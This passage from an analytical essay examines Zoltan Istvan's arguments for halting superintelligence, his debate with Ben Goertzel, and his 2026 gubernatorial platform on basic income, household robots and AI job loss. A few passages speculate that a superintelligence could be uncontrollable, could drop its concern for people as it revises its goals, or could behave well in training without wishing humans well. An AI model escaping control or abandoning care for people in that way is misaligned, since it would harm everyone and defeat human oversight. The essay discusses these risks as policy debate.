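But Istvan was alarmed because the life sciences had fallen behind, and slow progress in medicine lowers *b*. If *b* is only 10 percent, the person should oppose superintelligence only when the risk exceeds 89 percent. An ailing 80-year-old who took the Wager literally would want superintelligence built as soon as possible, at almost any risk to everyone else. The news that turned Istvan against AGI could just as easily have made him more desperate for it.

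A delay is easier to defend than a permanent ban. Suppose someone in their early fifties, as Istvan was, has a 15 percent chance of dying during a fifteen-year pause, and a superintelligence built today would have a 30 percent chance of killing them. Waiting improves their odds of survival if the pause brings the risk from superintelligence below about 18 percent. A 20-year-old is much less likely to die while waiting, so even a small gain in safety would justify the pause. Medical research can also continue during the pause with the help of AI well short of superintelligence, and this raises *b*.

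All these calculations, like the Wager, include only one person's survival. The case for a halt is much stronger if the other eight billion people count too, most of whom never agreed to the gamble. In Istvan's philosophy they matter less than he does, so his best reason for stopping superintelligence comes last under his Three Laws.

### Goertzel and the call for a halt

On 10 April 2025 Istvan debated the AI researcher Ben Goertzel at Goertzel's Ten Reckonings event in San Francisco. Goertzel helped to popularise the term AGI and has spent much of his career trying to build it. At the time of the debate, Istvan was quietly telling donors and journalists about his plan to run for governor, according to Zoltan Istvan Gyurko For Governor 2026's *News & Events* (2025).

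Goertzel had objected to this kind of fear ten years earlier, in a long response to Nick Bostrom. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, describes Bostrom as wanting advanced AI heavily regulated, and perhaps restricted to a small set of "government-approved researchers". He grants that the arguments for existential risk have some logical basis but thinks their supporters exaggerate them, showing that a terrible outcome is possible and then talking as if they had shown it to be likely. He says they also picture an AI as a reward maximiser, which makes the paper-clip disaster look natural, and then blame AI in general for a fault in one way of building it. Goertzel prefers to think of intelligence as open-ended, a process in which a mind keeps remaking itself and its goals in contact with the world.

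The complaint about possibility and likelihood is fair, but people can reasonably refuse a gamble they don't expect to lose. In the example of two nations racing, a risk of about 9 percent was enough to make a mutual halt stable. As for rewards, the leading companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Goertzel may be right that a different kind of AI would be safer, but that is a reason to worry about the kind companies are building. An open-ended mind is not obviously reassuring either, because as it keeps revising its goals, it could drop its concern for people.

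After the debate, Istvan made his case in another essay for Newsweek. He argued that people have managed to control nuclear weapons, but that a superintelligence may be impossible to control. He compared creating a being smarter than ourselves to inviting aliens to Earth without knowing what they want. He also argued that evolution doesn't oblige us to produce our own successors, and concluded that governments should halt work on superintelligence.

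The comparison with aliens is useful but too gloomy in one respect. Developers can train AI and study earlier, weaker versions of it, which nobody could do with aliens before they landed. Most models have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so a superintelligence would probably know us far better than an alien would. But good behaviour in training doesn't settle whether it would wish us well, so the comparison is sound on that point.

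Istvan has a stronger case against enthusiasts who say that people ought to make way for machines because machines are the next step in evolution. Something isn't good just because it tends to happen. A transhumanist should find this especially easy to accept, since evolution also gave us ageing, and Istvan has never thought that people had a duty to die of it. His opponents would do better to argue that superintelligent minds might have wonderful lives, worth more than our own. He would then have to explain why human survival should come first. But someone who accepted that argument could still support a delay, because a badly made superintelligence might be miserable or feel nothing.

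### His own objection to bans

In 2015 Istvan rejected a worldwide ban because, he said, stopping a technology has never really worked. He made much the same objection in the essay on robot rights, citing nuclear weapons as an example. By 2025 he was citing the same example to argue for stopping superintelligence.

His new argument answers part of the old one. The AI Imperative assumed that whoever built a superintelligence could control it. If they couldn't, building it first would bring no advantage, and a government that understood this would have little reason to race. Countries might agree not to build something that would harm its owner, even if they couldn't agree to give up a useful weapon.

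Every government would have to believe this, though. One that thought its own engineers could keep control would still see a prize, and would welcome its rivals stopping. Istvan says a superintelligence "may" be uncontrollable, and a president might decide to take that chance. A halt also needs some way to detect cheating, which the new argument doesn't provide.

The record on nuclear weapons is better than Istvan suggested in 2015. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade. Nine have it today, so treaties, inspections and pressure from allies evidently achieved something. But nine builders of superintelligence would be disastrous, and even one might be. A halt would have to work better than any arms agreement so far, at least until people knew how to build superintelligence safely.

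A ban has one practical advantage, since training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips and watch the data centres. Inspection would become harder as researchers found ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a ban that worked for ten years might fail in its twentieth year.

For that reason a delay may be more realistic than a permanent ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but they think people can slow it down until the world is ready. This avoids most of Istvan's old objection, because even if somebody always builds a banned technology eventually, it matters a great deal whether they do so in 2028 or 2040.

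### Still in favour of merging

Istvan kept talking about the danger when he ran for governor. In *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence*, Shapira asked him about campaigning on existential risk and about a global pause. Yet he hadn't given up on becoming a machine. In January 2026 he appeared on Ayush Prakash's podcast, in an episode whose title includes "Why We Should Emerge with Machines" (Prakash, 2026, *Zoltan Istvan*), where "emerge" is probably a slip for "merge". The same month he discussed cyborg implants with the podcaster Dave Asprey. According to Audible's description in *Meet the Governor Who Wants Humans to Become Cyborgs*, he wants to turn California into a test bed for "radical human upgrades".

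Someone can want brain implants and still oppose superintelligence, because an implant that restores sight or lets a paralysed person type needs only modest AI. In 2024 the race with China and Russia had turned Istvan against the idea of limiting AI until people could merge with it. If governments everywhere agreed to a halt, they would remove that obstacle and give people time to develop the technology for merging.

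The plan is harder to defend the more complete the merger is. Istvan's singularity requires a superintelligence for people to merge with, so a permanent halt would rule out the future he has promoted since his novel. A temporary halt would leave that future possible, but someone would eventually have to build the superintelligence, and merging would protect people only if they could merge with it before it was beyond their control.

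Uploading might also lead to superintelligence. A copy of a human mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain and could improve its own design would soon be far more capable than any person. People would understand its motives better than an alien's, at least at first. If Istvan's Singularity Disparity is right, whoever went first would try to stop everyone else from following. Any halt strict enough to prevent superintelligence would have to cover uploaded minds like this too, so an uploaded Istvan would presumably have to promise not to upgrade himself.

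## What did he want government to do about AI and jobs?

Istvan made his first detailed proposal about automation when he ran for governor of California as a Libertarian in 2018. He expected machines to take so many jobs that the state would need a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. His Libertarian friends objected that only higher taxes could pay for one. Lifeboat Foundation's *Is monetizing federal land the way to pay for basic income?*, an extract from one of his articles, proposes instead that California make deals with the federal government to lease out empty federal land. He called the payments a Federal Land Dividend.

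### Paying for it with land

Government agencies control about 45 percent of California, or more than 45 million acres. Istvan would have left the national parks alone and leased out much of the rest. In BIEN's *Interview California gubernatorial candidate proposes state wide basic income* (2017), he says tenants would have to return the land in the same condition or better.

Kaye, in *California Gov Candidate*, reports the fullest version of his sum for the state. Lifeboat Foundation's *It’s Time to Consider the Federal Land Dividend* reproduces part of a later Newsweek essay in which Istvan extends the plan to the whole country. He gives no rate of return in either, but the payments he promised imply one:

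| Step | California | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the land | $15 trillion | $150 trillion |
| Share leased | 75% | 60% |
| Value of the leased land | $11.25 trillion | $90 trillion |
| Recipients | 13 million households | 333 million people |
| Yearly payment to each | $57,500 | $12,000 |
| Total rent needed per year | $748 billion | $4 trillion |
| Return needed | 6.6% | 4.4% |

The number of households comes from his August 2017 interview with Merion West, in which he put the payment slightly lower, at $56,000.

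These returns look high for rent on undeveloped land, but the payments depend far more on the land's value. Even at 3 percent, a Californian household would receive about $26,000 a year. Istvan's figure for California works out at about $333,000 an acre, for an area that includes a good deal of the Mojave Desert. FEE, a free-market foundation, cites an official estimate that all federal land was worth $1.8 trillion in 2009, about one-eightieth of Istvan's $150 trillion. At that value, his $1,000 a month would fall to $12. FEE considers the estimate out of date, partly because property prices were falling at the time.

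Istvan counts natural resources as well as land, which may explain much of the gap. FEE reports that the government owns more than three trillion barrels of oil that companies can't currently lease. At $50 a barrel, that oil would be worth $150 trillion. But a landowner receives only a royalty, traditionally an eighth of the price on federal land. For the government to raise $4 trillion a year from royalties, companies would have to pump 640 billion barrels a year, about 17 times what the world uses. The oil would run out in less than five years, while Istvan expected the payments to last "for decades if not centuries".

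He told Kaye that the most valuable land was on the coast, where hundreds of thousands of acres were worth $500 billion to $1 trillion. Even at $1 trillion, the same 6.6 percent would give each household only about $5,100 a year. Much of that land also has private owners, so the state can't collect rent on it, although the California Coastal Commission, which Istvan likened to a "crime syndicate", restricts what they can build.

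Istvan admitted to Kaye that his numbers were "pretty optimistic" and that prices would plummet if all the land came up for sale at once. He proposed to start by leasing about 10 percent of it. By his valuation, that would pay a household about $7,700 a year, which would help but wouldn't replace the wages from a lost job.

He would also have needed the federal government's permission. Congress decided in 1976 to keep public land in public ownership, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump*, and the Supreme Court turned down Utah's 2024 petition to declare federal holdings in the state unconstitutional. Leasing is easier than selling because the government stays the owner, and it already charges ranchers to graze their animals. FEE points out that those fees don't cover the agencies' costs. Istvan told Kaye in reply that the Bureau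 of Land Management has a duty to conserve land, so its income is a poor guide to what a commercial landlord could earn. That is fair, and a smaller dividend could work. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year.

In December 2017 Merion West raised with Istvan the objection that people without work lose an essential part of human dignity. He answered that his dividend, by then $1,700 a month, was "a nice little bump to your normal job income", and that lazy people didn't deserve nice things. Eight years later he told an interviewer that he didn't want anyone to work ever again.

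### The 2026 platform

According to Zoltan Istvan Gyurko For Governor 2026, Istvan announced his next campaign for governor, this time as a Democrat, on 29 April 2025 and published an opening essay the next day. In *Why I’m Running for Governor of California*, he summed up his purpose: "I want to save California and America from the dangers of artificial intelligence."

Istvan campaigned on the danger of unemployment from AI. In *Issues* (Zoltan Istvan for Governor 2026), he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in 2025, manufacturers would produce tens of millions of humanoid robots in 2026, and the robots would start to dominate most workplaces by 2027. He expected them to replace half of California's workers by the end of the next governor's term in 2030, and almost everyone soon afterwards. By early 2026 he was telling Shapira that about 90 percent of people would lose their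 jobs within five to seven years.

His main remedy was still a basic income, now for every US citizen living legally in California. He promised to start work on it on his first day in office. He was open to any way of paying for it, but favoured taxes on robots and AI that took human jobs, along with money from government land, natural resources and cryptocurrency. He did not give an amount or a tax rate on the campaign's page.

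Paying each of California's roughly 34 million citizens $1,000 a month would cost about $400 billion a year, more than the state's entire budget of about $320 billion. A tax on automation could in principle raise that much if his forecast came true. Californian employers pay roughly $1.6 trillion a year in wages. If machines replaced half of that labour at little cost, a tax taking half of the savings would bring in $400 billion. The tax would also raise more money as machines replaced more workers, which is when people would need it most.

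Collecting it would be difficult, though. A company can replace a clerk in Fresno with software running in Texas, and it may have to cut prices to compete, which would pass the savings to customers before the state could tax them. California would also lose income tax from everyone who stopped earning. A state basic income would attract people from other states, and California probably couldn't make them wait for the money, because in 1999 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that paid newcomers lower welfare benefits. A national basic income would avoid most of these problems, but a governor can't enact one.

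Istvan also had an arguably selfish reason to want a basic income, one that fits his philosophy. He told Shapira that mass unemployment would bring riots, which would interrupt the scientific progress he needs to live indefinitely.

### One robot, one household

OnTheIssues records his promise to give or lease a humanoid robot to every household in California during a four-year term. The robots would cook, clean, do the laundry and look after children and pets. By early 2026 he was offering to "lend, lease, or sell" them, which is a much easier promise to keep because selling the robots would fulfill it.

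The company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in late 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month to rent. Buying 13 million would cost $260 billion, about four-fifths of a year's state budget. Renting one would take about half of a $1,000 monthly basic income. Prices may well fall, but a family that Istvan describes as one pay cheque from homelessness would probably prefer the cash.

He also wanted the robot to go to work in its owner's place. A family that lost its wages could then live on the robot's earnings, but an employer who could rent a robot directly would have no reason to pay the family more than the rental price. Once robots were plentiful, a robot would earn its owner little more than it cost to run.

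The platform included a working week of one or two days. To get there from a five-day week, AI would have to do 60 to 80 percent of all work, with people sharing the rest equally. He admitted to Shapira that he had chosen the number partly so that people wouldn't think him "too crazy", and that he expected almost nobody to be working in ten years.

Marco Fioretti, an Italian writer on technology, criticised the sections on AI and basic income in a mailing-list post, *AI e UBI, favole e granchi da aspirante Governatore della California* (2025). He wrote that they might work as the plot of a political satire, but that as a real programme they were "funny in all the wrong ways". Istvan answered this sort of ridicule in his interview with Shapira. He said that everyone had thought his robot pledge insane until Elon Musk announced that Tesla would stop making two of its cars and turn to robots.

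Tesla's decision gives Istvan some support because it shows that a large company expects a market for humanoids, but it doesn't fund 13 million of them. Fioretti fairly mocks the timetable and the missing costs, though the basic income itself deserves less mockery, because a government that expected mass unemployment would need some way to support people.

### What he left out

Istvan told Shapira that there was at least a 50 percent chance of AI killing most human beings, probably within ten years, but his platform didn't mention this. He said he had begun the campaign with a gloomier message, but it "fell on deaf ears", and people struggling to buy food thought he was a freak. He had plenty of ideas about superintelligence, but "they're not campaigning ideas". He said he would make the issue an absolute top priority once in office.

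Shapira called this "a little bit of a Trojan horse strategy", although Istvan disclosed his aim on a public podcast. If he had won, he could hardly have claimed a mandate to halt superintelligence from voters who had chosen him for free money and robots, and he would have needed the legislature's help to attempt it.

Istvan supported a treaty with China and a "pause button" built into AI hardware. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, so only the federal government could make one with China. A governor of California has some power over AI companies, many of which are based there. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. A year later he signed a milder one that requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. As governor, Istvan could have signed a stricter bill if the legislature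 had passed one. But companies could respond by training their models in another state, and a dangerous superintelligence built there could still reach Californians.

### Has AI begun to take the jobs?

Istvan's early dates were wrong. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, so making tens of millions in 2026 would have required more than a thousandfold increase in a year. That matters to the 2030 forecast because a large share of jobs, from nursing to roofing, require physical work.

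Progress on computer work has been much faster. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had reached 41.3 percent.

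That doesn't mean AI can replace 41 percent of freelancers, because someone has to check the AI's projects and redo the ones it got wrong. Suppose that checking a project takes a tenth as long as doing it, that failed attempts are useless, and that the AI costs almost nothing. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, using the AI makes the work take 7.5 percent longer. At 41.3 percent it saves about 31 percent of the time, and at 90 percent it saves 80 percent. An AI can therefore improve for years with little effect on employment, then have a large effect quite suddenly.

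Saving a lot of time doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs in proportion. If projects took 31 percent less labour and became cheaper, customers might order more of them, and an increase of about 46 percent would keep everyone busy. Most jobs also include tasks that nobody would put in a freelance brief. Istvan expects AI to become better at medicine than his wife, an obstetrician. Even if it surpassed her at diagnosis, she might still have to deliver the babies, reassure the parents and answer for mistakes.

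His best answer is that AI will eventually be better at all of these. In the past, people replaced by machines could move to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI and robots become cheaper and better at every task, including new ones, extra demand will mostly create work for more machines. Some people would still pay for a human priest or footballer, but probably not enough to employ half the population.

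Hiring in the United States was weak during Istvan's campaign, but employment had not collapsed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported unemployment of 4.3 percent in January 2026, and by its revised figures, employers added fewer than 200,000 jobs in all of 2025. Istvan was right to tell Shapira that job creation had reached a plateau. He blamed AI and cited Amazon, which had just cut 16,000 jobs. But those cuts were about 1 percent of Amazon's workforce, and tariffs and lower immigration were also slowing job growth.

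These figures don't rule out his forecast for 2030. California has about 18 million jobs, so half would be 9 million. If losses began in 2026 and doubled every year for five years to reach that total, they would be about 290,000 in the first year and more than 4.6 million in the fifth. The first year's losses, 1.6 percent of all jobs, could easily be mistaken for those of an ordinary bad year. January's figures also predate Claude Fable 5.2 by ten months. But his forecast requires robots to improve and spread about as quickly as software has, and nothing in the employment data yet suggests that.

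Istvan left the race before the public could vote on any of this. He had told Shapira he thought 15 percent of the vote might be enough to reach the top two in the crowded 2 June primary. Candidates had until 6 March to withdraw (California Secretary of State, 2026). Istvan announced on 24 February, after ten months of campaigning, that he was dropping out because he wasn't competitive enough.
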